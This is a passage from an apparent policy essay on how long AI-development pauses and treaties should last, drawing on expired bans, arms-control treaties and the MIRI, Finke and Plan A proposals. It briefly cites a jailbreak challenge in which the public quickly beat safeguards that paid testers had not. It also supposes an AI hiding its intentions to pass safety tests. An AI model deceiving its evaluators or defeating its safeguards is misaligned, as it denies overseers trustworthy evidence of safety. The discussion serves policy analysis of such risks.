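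In 2008 that advantage passed to opponents of the offshore drilling ban. The ban then covered nearly 86 per cent of the outer continental shelf, and high gas prices were driving a campaign to let it lapse, according to a briefing from that September, *Appropriations Riders Blocking Development of OCS and Oil Shale Resources* (2008). Congress left the rider out of the next spending act, which the Senate passed by 78 votes to 12 (JURIST, *US Senate approves expiration of moratorium on offshore oil drilling*, 2008). The act also paid for security and disaster relief and kept the government running, and a senator who wanted to save the ban would have had to vote against all of that, so the vote is not a measure of how many senators wanted drilling. The ban expired on 30 September 2008.

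President George W. Bush had already lifted some separate presidential bans in July. Even so, by May 2011 the government had not held a single lease sale in the reopened areas, according to Hagerty. Congress had more than two years to restore the ban before any company bought drilling rights there. An AI developer with chips and a finished plan could start a training run far sooner after a pause expired.

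The federal ban on assault weapons, a category of semi-automatic guns, was never renewed. The House of Representatives approved it in May 1994 by 216 votes to 214, so one changed vote would have defeated it. When it became law that September, it included a clause ending it after ten years. With a majority that thin, a concession like this could have decided whether the ban passed by winning over a few doubters.

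In 2003, supporters introduced a bill to make the ban permanent. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach an extension to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the whole bill 90 to 8. President Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the House never voted on one, and the ban expired on 13 September 2004. Gersen cites a newspaper account that blamed lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics.

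This is the clearest real example of the default deciding the outcome. The Senate had voted to keep the ban and the president said he supported it, but the House's inaction was enough to end it. If the 1994 ban had been permanent, its opponents would have had to get a repeal through that same Senate. They would probably have failed in 2004, though they might have succeeded later.

### Two bans that lawmakers keep renewing

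Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005. Parliament has since extended it five times, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and the end of 2030. The moratorium does not apply to field trials or to the sale of genetically modified food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

Switzerland's reasons for extending its moratorium on GM crops have changed. In 2009 the government wanted three more years so that a national research programme on the crops' benefits and risks could finish, with a final report due in mid-2012, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. The moratorium has now outlasted that date by 14 years. By 2025 the government was working on a special law for new plant-breeding techniques, but Swissinfo reported that it would not be ready in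 time to avoid a legal vacuum when the moratorium expired. The lower house voted for another extension by 153 to 42 with one abstention, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). The upper house also approved it, with no votes against and two abstentions.

Oh's argument fits this case well. Even a politician who wanted modified crops in Swiss fields had some reason to prefer the moratorium to a gap in the law. Officials' delays also prolonged the restraint, as they did with the American pause on gain-of-function research, although the Swiss parliament had to vote on each extension.

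The Swiss parliament also used the renewals to reconsider the moratorium's terms. When it extended the moratorium to 2021, it rejected a motion to extend it to 2025, as Swissinfo's *Parliament backs extension of GMO moratorium* reports. With the next extension, it told the government to propose rules for gene-edited plants by mid-2024. In 2025 a parliamentary committee wanted only two more years, but the government persuaded both chambers to agree to five. Regular expiry gave lawmakers repeated chances to loosen the ban, which supporters of expiry dates would count as a success.

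The American ban on heritable embryo editing has also lasted, although Congress has to renew it every year. It is a rider to the bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and was first signed on 18 December 2015 (Cohen and Adashi, 2016, *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*). The rider forbids the agency to spend money reviewing applications for research in which scientists deliberately create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. Researchers need the FDA's clearance to start a clinical trial, so the rider blocks such trials.

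In May 2019, only six months after He Jiankui's announcement, a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft bill. The full committee put it back by voice vote in June, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research in Ag* (2019). Nita Lowey, who chaired the committee, disliked the ban because Congress had first added it without debate, but she accepted it. Sanford Bishop, who had taken it out, said that after hearing from colleagues he saw it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for the subject acted. Scientific American reported that some Democrats who had seemed ready to drop the ban now wanted Congress to debate the ethics separately.

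Seven years later the rider was still there, as Section 734 of the spending bill for the 2027 budget year, which passed on 4 June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). Congress adopted the ban as a temporary measure, but it has continued for a decade, partly because renewing it is easier than holding the debate that might replace it.

These two bans have survived in favourable conditions. Few companies were losing much money because of either one, and supporters could point to worrying things that might happen if it lapsed. The gun and drilling bans had determined opponents with an industry behind them. A ban on training more powerful AI would also have such opponents, and they would be richer. But these four cases differ in too many ways to show how much the size of the industry mattered.

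### Permanent bans need upkeep too

Supporters of a permanent ban still have to win votes. Congress must approve about a third of the US federal budget each year, which Gersen considers similar in effect to temporary legislation. If an agency's inspectors depend on that money, opponents of an AI ban could leave the ban in place and refuse to pay for its enforcement. They could also follow the model of the embryo rider and forbid the agency to spend money on a particular kind of inspection.

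Even without a sunset clause, a fixed limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve, so its supporters would need new votes to keep lowering it.

When they write the law, lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting a regulator lower the limit without a new vote, or by funding inspections with fees that do not depend on the yearly budget. Either measure would make the ban last longer, which would also make it harder to pass.

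### Expiry dates in AI legislation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has no general expiry date, but the European Commission must review it at regular intervals. Only some of the Commission's powers under the Act are temporary, such as the power to change the list of high-risk uses. These powers last for five years from 1 August 2024, then renew automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also has no general expiry date.

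Automatic extension is a compromise between a permanent law and an ordinary sunset clause. It protects a measure from being forgotten or crowded off the agenda, which is roughly what ended the assault weapons ban in the House, but not from a body that is willing to object. Lawmakers could also guard against objections by requiring them from more than one body, or by requiring a large majority, as the whaling commission does before it lifts its ban.

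The best-known time limit in an American AI bill applied to a restraint on state regulation rather than on AI development. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Facing opposition in the Senate, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A shorter term does not always win enough votes, particularly when opponents think five years of AI development is long enough to do serious harm.

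An expiry date can also support restraint when lawmakers attach it to a permission. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that this would force Congress to reconsider at least every two years whether to keep an army, and would give the opposition a regular chance to warn the public. An AI law could likewise ban training above a certain size permanently and let companies apply for permits that lapse after two years. If no one acted to renew a permit, the ban would apply to that company again and its training would have to stop.

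Officials would still face constant pressure to renew permits, because a company with a permit would have staff, customers and investors who depended on it. Officials would find it harder to refuse a renewal than a first application. Army funding is a cautionary example, since Congress must renew it at least every two years and the United States has still kept a large standing army for generations.

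## How long should an AI treaty run, and how should it end?

A treaty with no expiry date is easier to escape than a national ban with none. The ban stays in force until its opponents win a vote to repeal it, whereas most arms treaties let any member leave after giving notice, without the others' consent. The people drafting an AI treaty therefore have to settle its length, what happens when members disagree about continuing, and what a country must give up when it leaves.

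If an AI treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars members from withdrawing, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks one likely case for this plea would be a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

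Three detailed proposals answer these questions in very different ways.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Finke's proposal | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | Roughly a decade, including a pause from the mid-2030s to about 2040 |
| What loosens the limits | A decision by the governing council | Conditions that a new organisation writes and the parties accept | Confidence that AI systems are aligned |
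| If the parties cannot agree | The limits stay | The agreement ends | The pause can continue |
| Price of leaving | 12 months' notice and the loss of the means to build dangerous AI | 4 months' notice | Destruction of data centres built under the deal |

### Unlimited, but with a heavy price for leaving

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, takes its exit clause from Cold War arms control. A country may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable.

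A country that left the treaty could still face enforcement. Scher and colleagues would let members act against any state, whether or not it belonged to the treaty, on credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would start with sanctions and visa bans, but they could go on to sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. The other members would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate action as a provocation. The country that acted would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop.

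On paper, this clause makes withdrawal almost useless as a way to rejoin the race. A government determined to race would refuse to surrender its chips, and the clause would matter mainly because that refusal would warn everyone else. One of the drafters has admitted to little confidence in the exact terms but argues that they would not much change the choice facing states. Members could run existing AI models on monitored chips, while outsiders would get no chips or risk having their projects disrupted. A sceptic in the same discussion asked how a president could persuade a party and its business backers to give up power permanently.

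### A timetable that assumes the treaty will fail

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project starts from the opposite expectation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), published with the plan in July, the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal around 2029 and stop new training while they negotiate. They resume in the early 2030s under a shared ceiling on capability, which both raise at the same rate. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human experts, and use large numbers of these systems for safety research. Around 2040, if the research has succeeded, they give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and development speeds up again.

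The scenario's reasons for not waiting longer are mostly ways that time works against the deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, ranks the collapse of the agreement as the biggest risk of going too slowly, followed by cheating. The group expects inspectors to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, which could eventually let a country train dangerous AI on a few scattered machines that no inspector would find.

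These reasons support a deadline of a decade or two, but not 2040 specifically. Alexander says the scenario starts its final acceleration in that year "just for narrative flow". He would have people wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advised it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, would also let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. So 2040 is a target date, and the pause would not end automatically then.

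A comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, gives about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would dissolve or become significantly degraded before 2040, and only about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected by then. If the deal began in 2029, a 50 per cent chance of failure over 11 years would mean a constant risk of about 6 per cent a year. At that rate, a treaty has about a one in five chance of lasting 25 years.

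The AI Futures Project's main argument against a longer shutdown, which it calls Plan S, is that even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and the race would then resume in worse conditions. The project is not certain of this. In the discussion of its announcement, Kokotajlo called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A contributor to the project preferred to limit computing power heavily and let algorithms improve, and thought that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

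The 6 per cent yearly risk of collapse is a guess about a treaty that has never existed, and the risk may differ between the two plans. Plan A would require two rivals to build much more powerful AI together while trusting their inspectors, whereas a shutdown would require them to give up enormous profits. Either plan could be the more likely to collapse. If the shutdown's yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 6, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 25 years, and the argument for hurrying would be much weaker.

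The authors expect the deal to fail, so they also plan for its collapse. Countries would go on building data centres during the deal, so a race after its collapse could use ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. Kokotajlo wants a collapse to return everyone roughly to where they started. Each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each would build its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

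In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign countries with their own interests. He also points out that vulnerability may not bring stability. That seems right, since a country that expected the deal to fail would have a reason to strike first, while its own data centres were still standing. Even if the chips were destroyed, the models and methods developed during the deal would remain, so the world would not fully return to where it was.

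### What should have to be true before the limits loosen?

Finke noticed that drafters had written a lot about what to restrict and very little about when to stop. He found that none of the arms and environmental treaties he studied, including the nuclear, biological and ozone agreements, specifies the achievement that would end it. Their provisions on ending mainly cover a member that wants to leave before the goal is reached.

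He imagines an agreement among China and the members of NATO that caps the compute anyone may use to train a model. A relaxation condition is a test that raises the cap once somebody has met it. He judges possible tests by four criteria, in roughly this order of importance:

- Accuracy: the test should track the real level of danger, even when companies try to pass it without becoming safer and opponents of AI try to stop anybody passing.
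- Preservation of sovereignty: a government whose view of AI changes should have a plausible way out, or it may simply cheat.
- Verifiability: everybody should be able to see whether somebody has met the condition.
- Precedent: governments are more likely to trust a kind of condition that has worked before.

A fixed end date does very well on verifiability and precedent, because anyone can tell when it has passed and many treaties have used one. It does badly on accuracy, because AI may not be safe to develop by then. Finke adds that the limits might also have to cover developers' preparations for the expiry, which are harder to police. A known date also tells everyone who wants to influence the renewal when to apply pressure. He still thinks a date could be a useful stopgap while experts work out something better.

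Tests of safety are more accurate in principle but much harder to write. An expert council could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the limits, but governments might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more willing to take risks. A list of technical problems to solve, like the prize problems in mathematics, would be clearer, but nobody knows which solutions would be enough.

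One of Finke's examples shows how a clear test could mislead. Developers paid people to look for a single strategy that would get past a model's safeguards on ten harmful requests. Nobody found one in 3,000 hours. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first test would have raised its limit because of safeguards that the public could defeat in less than a week.

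Counting accidents is also a flawed way to decide when to loosen the limits. A period without AI incidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. One database attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors. Finke also considers loosening the limits only once a single international AI project is created, but a country that the project needed could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

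Finke would postpone the question of when to relax the restrictions. The agreement would restrict training from the first day and set up an organisation that would have five years to write the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study damage to the ozone layer without promising to cut anything. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. No state has withdrawn from either. But ozone depletion was slow and AI is developing quickly, so Finke would put the restrictions first.

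The agreement is weakest in year five, when the parties would have to accept the organisation's conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume training could therefore end the agreement by rejecting every set of conditions and refusing an extension. Finke mentions a variation in which a chosen subset of the members could decide, which would take the veto away from the others but leave it with the most powerful states. The proposed organisation would also have a deadline, and the biologists and officials who had to replace earlier research pauses with rules took far longer than they had planned.

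### Twelve months' notice or four?

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months. If a member gives notice as soon as it learns of the project, it will be free to respond by the time the outsider has finished. The political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined 86 agreements and found that 72 per cent had notice periods at least that long.

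MIRI's 12-month notice period is meant to do the opposite and protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. Each month of notice gives them time to prepare, but it also keeps an honest government bound by the treaty while it faces a real threat from outside. The right length depends on which danger is greater. If nearly every country with chips has joined, the main threat comes from members, and a long notice period is better. Finke accepts the premise, since he would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could plausibly build frontier AI.

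A notice period is useful only if the departing country keeps to the limits until the period ends. A country that has spent years secretly preparing could give notice on the day it was ready. In Gan's model of a pause, the time a follower needs to catch up with the leader shrinks from 12 months to under six in two years, so four months' warning would become a larger share of the time available to respond.

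### Why governments like short terms

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) explains limited terms as a way for states to deal with uncertainty about how a treaty's benefits will be divided, even when they are confident that it will benefit them all. If the treaty is permanent, one of them may be stuck with a bad share. A limited term lets them see how the agreement works and then renegotiate the division. The greater the uncertainty, the more valuable this is.

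Koremenos adds that the value falls when it is hard to tell how an agreement is working. This is a problem for AI treaties. During a pause, governments would learn a good deal about inspections and might learn something about safety research. But they would learn much less about how dangerous the forbidden systems would have been, because nobody would be building them. Five years without a disaster could mean that the pause had prevented one or that there had never been much danger.

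In *Climate Contracts*, Bård Harstad (2012) uses a model to show that countries invest too little in cleaner technology when a climate agreement is short or close to its end. In the model, countries agree on limits to pollution but cannot write into the agreement how much each should invest. Countries hold back because one that has invested can cut its pollution cheaply, so the others can press it to cut more at the next negotiation.

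An AI pause would create similar incentives. Suppose a country could spend 6 on converting its chip factories to other products, which would make the pause 1 a year cheaper for it. Suppose it also expects its rival to exploit this saving by demanding tighter limits at the next negotiation, so it counts only the savings made before the treaty expires. Under a five-year treaty, it would save at most 5 and so would not convert the factories. Under a ten-year treaty, converting at the start would save 10 and be worthwhile, but converting with fewer than six years left would not.

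The incentive is probably stronger for AI than in Harstad's model, because a country that kept its factories would also be in a stronger position if the talks failed. A short treaty could therefore leave both sides with idle chips, intact research teams and good reasons to keep them. Finke's worry about developers preparing for the expiry date also applies to governments, even those that hope the treaty will be renewed.

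Harstad's remedy is to set tighter limits in short agreements than in long ones, and to tighten the limits of a long agreement towards its end. Countries should also renegotiate before an agreement expires, so that they never reach its last years. For AI, this would mean lowering the compute cap as the expiry date approached. A falling cap suits a technology in which a fixed cap gets weaker every year, but most proposals for ending a pause loosen the limits in stages instead.

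In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Marco Battaglini and Harstad (2016) show that short terms can also be useful as a threat that helps bring about a long agreement. In their model, a small group of countries commits only briefly because it hopes others will join later, and a short agreement discourages investment. A large group commits for a long time. A country has more to lose by staying out if its absence would turn a long agreement into a short, less effective one, so it may join.

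That mechanism might bring in important countries that aren't competing for first place, such as the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines. The United States and China could offer them a long agreement if all the main chip suppliers joined, and a two-year one otherwise. The mechanism would do less to bring in the United States and China, because there would hardly be a treaty if either stayed out.

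### Treaties that ended

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It was to last at least until the end of 1936 and would then continue unless a member gave two years' notice, so members did not have to renew it. But one member's notice would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. By then, Japanese designers had been working for some time on battleships of about 64,000 tons, although the treaty's limit was 35,000. Japan began building the first, the *Yamato*, ten months after the treaty ended.

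The two years' notice gave the other powers warning, and they met to negotiate a replacement, although Japan walked out of the talks. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause, which is puzzling, because the treaty ended when a member used its right to end it. Two years was a useful warning because a new battleship took years to build, but a large AI training run takes months.

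New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a fixed term of ten years from February 2011. The parties could extend it once, by up to five years, and they did so two days before it was due to expire in 2021. On-site inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe those limits for one more year if the United States did the same. No binding agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

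Astral Codex Ten treats New START and the earlier START treaty as the clearest precedent for an AI deal that eventually collapses. New START's expiry date determined when its legal limits ended, because the treaty allowed no second extension. But by 2023 the dispute over the war in Ukraine had ended any prospect of resuming inspections, and a treaty with no end date would not have brought them back. When the limits ended, the two sides had not inspected each other's weapons for almost six years.

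The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, had no end date. The United States gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and withdrew in June 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty stopped the country from protecting itself against attacks by terrorists and hostile states. Work on an interceptor site in Alaska began within days of the withdrawal. Russia responded by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had never come into force. The ABM Treaty's unlimited duration did not keep the United States, the stronger party, from leaving once it thought the treaty no longer served its interests.

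The 2015 Iran nuclear deal capped Iran's working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years, and its enrichment level and uranium stockpile for 15. Critics said the deal only postponed a bomb. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, he called the expiry dates unacceptable, though none of those limits had yet expired. Iran began to exceed them about a year later. The expiry dates therefore weakened the deal long before they arrived, because they gave opponents an argument against it while it was still working.

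The same deal also had an unusually clever default. If any participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, the United Nations sanctions that had been lifted would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but here a veto could only block the vote to keep the old ones off. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. They acted then partly because the power to use it was due to expire that October.

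### The treaty that members made permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 with a term of 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted it to last indefinitely, but countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, were reluctant to give up the bomb forever under a treaty whose effects nobody knew. After the 25 years, a conference was to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods, and a majority of the parties could decide for all. Koremenos uses the case to illustrate the value of a trial period.

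In 1995 many non-aligned countries opposed making the NPT permanent. The nuclear powers had promised to pursue disarmament, and these countries saw the chance to refuse an extension as their only real means of holding the nuclear powers to that promise. Indonesia and others proposed successive terms of 25 years. Supporters of permanence replied that a country which expected the treaty to end would keep its nuclear options open, and so would its neighbours. They also warned that the treaty provided for only one decision on extension, so after a single fixed term it might end unless the parties amended it, which was extremely difficult.

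Supporters of an indefinite extension could show that they had a majority, and on 11 May the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles, including a target of finishing negotiations on a nuclear test ban by 1996. Negotiators met that target, but the test ban has still not come into force. The opponents had a point about leverage, because they could no longer withhold renewal to press for disarmament. Their frustration contributed to a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons outright, which no nuclear power has signed.

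The NPT also shows the weakness of letting a country leave a treaty without first giving up its nuclear facilities. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving with one day's notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal, but this did not stop the test. Under MIRI's clause, North Korea would have had to give up its reactor and reprocessing plant before it could lawfully leave. It would almost certainly have refused, but the other members would have had a clear breach to respond to three years before the first test.

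### How often states leave

Countries rarely withdraw from treaties. In *Exiting Treaties*, Laurence Helfer (2005) counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,000 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, or fewer than one for every three agreements. The NPT has had around 190 members for decades, and only North Korea has left. That is one withdrawal in roughly 9,000 years of membership, summed across countries. Finke found no withdrawals from the Biological Weapons Convention.

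These rates are a poor guide to an AI treaty, because most members of the NPT were never going to build a bomb, just as most members of an AI treaty could not train a frontier model. Such a treaty would depend on the few states that could. The ABM treaty had two important members, and one of them, the United States, left after 30 years. The United States is also the only country to have left the Paris climate agreement, and it has done so twice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined. Their withdrawal gives some support to Finke's fear of an outsider gaining ground.

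The American departures from the Paris Agreement also show how delay can help, since a waiting period that spans an election gives the next government a chance to stay. No country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and the notice period was a year. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined within about four months. When Trump announced the second withdrawal in January 2025, the three years had passed, so only the year's notice applied, and the United States left in January 2026.

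### Changing the default without frightening states away

An expiry date does less damage to a treaty than to a national law, because each government can leave a treaty anyway. Suppose the United States and China review an AI treaty in years 5, 10 and 15. At each review, each government independently has a 70 per cent chance of wanting the treaty to continue, a 20 per cent chance of being lukewarm (willing to let it lapse, but not to take the blame for walking out) and a 10 per cent chance of being hostile enough to leave.

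| Rule | Treaty survives one review | Treaty survives all three |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses unless both renew it | 49% | 12% |
| It continues unless one of them leaves | 81% | 53% |
| It continues unless both agree to end it | 91% | 75% |

Moving from the first rule to the second protects the treaty from lukewarm governments but not from hostile ones. The third rule takes away the right to leave, and its figures hold only if a hostile government obeys a treaty it would rather quit. Finke thinks governments without an acceptable way out are more likely to cheat. If so, much of the third rule's apparent gain over the second would disappear.

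Governments are also more likely to sign a treaty they can leave. On these figures, for an expiring treaty to have the same chance of giving 20 years of restraint as an unlimited one with an exit right, it would have to be about 4.5 times as likely to win agreement. For a national ban, the ratio was about 23. An expiry date might well be worth accepting if it were the only way to get both governments to sign.

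It may not be necessary, though. Finke's proposal could keep its five-year deadline for writing the relaxation conditions and change only what follows a failure to agree. The existing limits would stay, and any government that could not accept this would have to give notice and explain why it was leaving. Governments would give up little sovereignty, because each could still leave, and the treaty would not end just because two of them could not agree on the conditions. A government that wanted permanent limits could abuse the rule by rejecting every set of conditions, so the other members would need the exit right as a check.

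Snapback could reduce the danger of loosening limits too early. If the parties raised the compute cap, the increase could lapse after two years unless both confirmed it, so either party could restore the tighter cap if it had doubts. Governments should find it easier to give up a temporary permission than a right they already had. Snapback works less well for AI than for sanctions, because a model trained under the higher cap would still exist when the cap came down, and its owner might already have published the weights.

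A trial period followed by permanence, as in the NPT, is the best precedent for getting reluctant states to join. The NPT's 25-year trial would be far too long for AI if the limits were never adjusted, since Gan's pause fails within three years in every case where a date was found. A trial of a few years would keep most of the benefit if the cap tightened on schedule and a majority of members could make the treaty permanent. That majority would have to include the United States and China, because a treaty made permanent without them would no longer bind the countries that matter.

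A penalty for leaving is the hardest feature to persuade governments to accept. MIRI's surrender of chips and Plan A's vulnerable data centres address the real problem, which is that a departing country keeps its capabilities, but a government that would accept either must already be very afraid of superintelligence. Winning the race may also not be worth breaching the treaty. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, raises the question of whether finishing third would be a disaster or would merely leave the losers as billionaires among trillionaires. If governments expected the milder outcome, few would leave, and a moderate notice period might be enough. If they expected a disaster, they would want the penalty for their rivals but resist it for themselves, so it could only work if it applied equally to both.

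## Could a pause last too long?

Penalties for leaving a treaty and bans that last until they are repealed both keep a pause in place whether or not the world still needs it. Once a pause is law, people who want to develop AI have to win a vote to repeal it, and they may lose even when most lawmakers agree with them.

If a ban came up for repeal every five years, and repeal needed the agreement of three independent bodies that each had a 70 per cent chance of favouring it, the ban would still last about 15 years on average. Supporters of repeal may also be hard to mobilise, because the people who would have benefited from a forbidden technology, such as patients whom an uninvented drug would have helped, seldom know who they are.

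### A forecast from 2023

In 2023, a contributor to an online debate about pausing AI estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of an indefinite pause. The writer meant legal limits, with no fixed end date, that would hold back AI able to do nearly all intellectual work cheaply. The limits would have to delay the spread of such AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market, but they need not be permanent.

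Governments might ban such AI outright, extend a temporary ban, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. The writer expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody could prove a new system safe. An AI that hid its intentions might pass any test, so a rule requiring proof could block development for decades. Idle chips would also make lifting the pause more alarming every year, and a government that expected a sudden jump in capabilities might well extend the pause again.

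The historical examples are weaker than this reasoning. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research is listed among the moratoria that governments lifted quickly, but it lasted more than three years. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium is listed among those that became permanent bans, but the Soviet Union broke it in 1961, and the 1963 treaty was a new, narrower agreement.

No government has imposed anything like an indefinite pause since 2023, and the AI companies' own pauses have lasted weeks. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, which had no deadline. If the chance of such a pause had been 30 per cent, spread evenly over 30 years, three years without one would have lowered it to about 28 per cent.

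The writer also predicted that demands for restriction would grow as AI improved, and they have. MIRI has drafted a treaty, for example, and Amodei has called for slower progress. Strict rules could more plausibly lead to an indefinite pause than an outright ban could, because the capability thresholds that Amodei wants would amount to a ban if no developer could ever show that its models were safe enough.

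### What happened to nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that regulation stopped without a formal ban. It has always been legal to build reactors in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has stayed at roughly 100 gigawatts since 1990. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the regulator demanded changes to plants already under construction, which caused delays that added interest to the construction loans.

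Utilities had begun to cancel reactors before the accident, though, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Later projects ran into trouble even with permission to build. In 2012 the regulator approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first such approval since 1978. They came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, up from an original estimate of about $14 billion. A similar project in South Carolina also had permission, but its owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

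The effects of rules and costs are hard to separate, because strict rules raise costs. After three decades with hardly any construction, the nuclear industry had also lost many of the people and suppliers who knew how to build reactors. A restraint can therefore have effects long after work can legally resume.

State bans on new nuclear reactors are a better test of whether a pause can last too long. In 1976 California banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Nearly 50 years later the United States still had no permanent repository, so a ban that sounded temporary was still in force. But utilities also built almost no new reactors in states without such a law, so the bans were probably not the main obstacle.

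Germany's nuclear moratorium seems to be the clearest case of a pause that became permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government announced a three-month moratorium and shut down the oldest reactors. That June, parliament voted by a large majority to phase out nuclear power, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. The pause became permanent through this vote, not through inertia, and the vote returned the country to a 2002 policy that the government had relaxed only months before the accident.

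Several governments have since lifted their restrictions on nuclear power. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed theirs between 2016 and 2022, and in 2025 the Belgian parliament repealed a phase-out law from 2003. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Congress also passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

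The laws restricting nuclear power gave way fairly quickly once rich customers wanted the electricity. They had lasted for decades partly because few companies were trying to build plants. Companies would want to resume AI development from the first day of a pause, so inertia would probably protect a pause less well than it protected those laws.

### Dangers that build up and dangers that come with a step

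The harm done by a long pause depends on the risks people face during it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up with time spent in some condition, so the longer people live without defences against asteroids, the more likely one is to hit them. A step risk comes from making a change, such as building the first superintelligence, and does not grow just because time passes. According to *State vs step risk*, an online reference article, a step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because the right choice depends on the particular risk.

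During a pause on AI, safety research can make the eventual deployment of more advanced AI less dangerous, but people remain exposed for longer to pandemics, nuclear war, ordinary disease and the misuse of existing AI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who valued only their own survival should accept an even higher risk, since they are far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to die out.

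### The case for short delays

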